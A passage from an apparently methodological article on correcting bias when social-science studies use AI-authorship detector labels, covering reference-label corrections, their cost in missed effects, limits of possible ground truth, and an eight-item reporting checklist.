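Suppose a detector wrongly flags ten human posts, and each post has a one in ten chance of being sampled for validation. On average, nine of them keep the value 1, and the sampled one gets 1 + (0 − 1)/0.1 = −9. The ten values add up to zero, the true number of AI posts among them. The regression uses these corrected values in place of the labels. Because the researcher chose the sampling probabilities, the errors cancel on average even if they are correlated with the outcome.

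Corrections of this kind make results less precise. Baumann and colleagues found that they reduced false discoveries to the intended rate but increased the rate of missed effects by up to 60 percentage points. Using 100 human labels and no model labels gave false discoveries in about 10% of cases, compared with 30% to 40% when researchers mixed human and model labels without a correction. If the main worry is reporting an effect that doesn't exist, a small, carefully labelled sample may be better than a million automatic labels.

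Small random samples can also miss the posts that matter most to a result. In Yue and Vance's simulations with 250 reference labels, the 95% intervals from design-based supervised learning contained the true value 93% of the time on average, but only 79% in the worst case. Their method, Threadsafe, samples more heavily from comments that strongly affect the result and whose labels are hard to predict. With 1,000 to 8,000 labels, its intervals for the main results were typically about three-quarters as wide. About a thousand human labels were enough to rule out Haiku's rising trend.

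People's ratings can define what counts as toxic, but they can't establish who wrote a short post, because reading it doesn't reveal the author. Old posts can't serve as the reference sample because they are not a random sample of recent ones. Using a stronger detector for the reference labels would shift the corrected results towards that detector's output, including its mistakes.

Better reference labels would have to come from evidence about how each post was written. Researchers could sample posts at random and ask the people who posted them how they wrote them, or recruit users who agree to write in software that logs their typing and prompts. Some people will refuse or hide their AI use, so these labels would also contain errors. Without such evidence, researchers can still correct an estimate of the overall share of AI-written posts and test an analysis on old posts, but they can't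 guarantee that a regression on AI labels is unbiased.

### What to report

A study that uses AI-authorship labels should publish:

1. The definition of "AI-written", including the unit, the minimum share of AI wording and the treatment of edited text and "mixed" verdicts.
2. The detector's name, version and dates of use, with the threshold or full prompt and when the researchers fixed it.
3. The minimum post length, and the share of posts that got no verdict.
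4. The source, dates and size of the human controls, including the number of authors.
5. The models and prompts behind the AI controls, and any overlap with the detector's training data.
6. Sensitivity and the false-positive rate, with 95% intervals, for every group that the study compares.
7. The raw flag rate next to the corrected prevalence, with an interval that includes the uncertainty in the error rates.
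8. For any regression, the result of the same analysis on posts from before language models, and the source of any reference labels.
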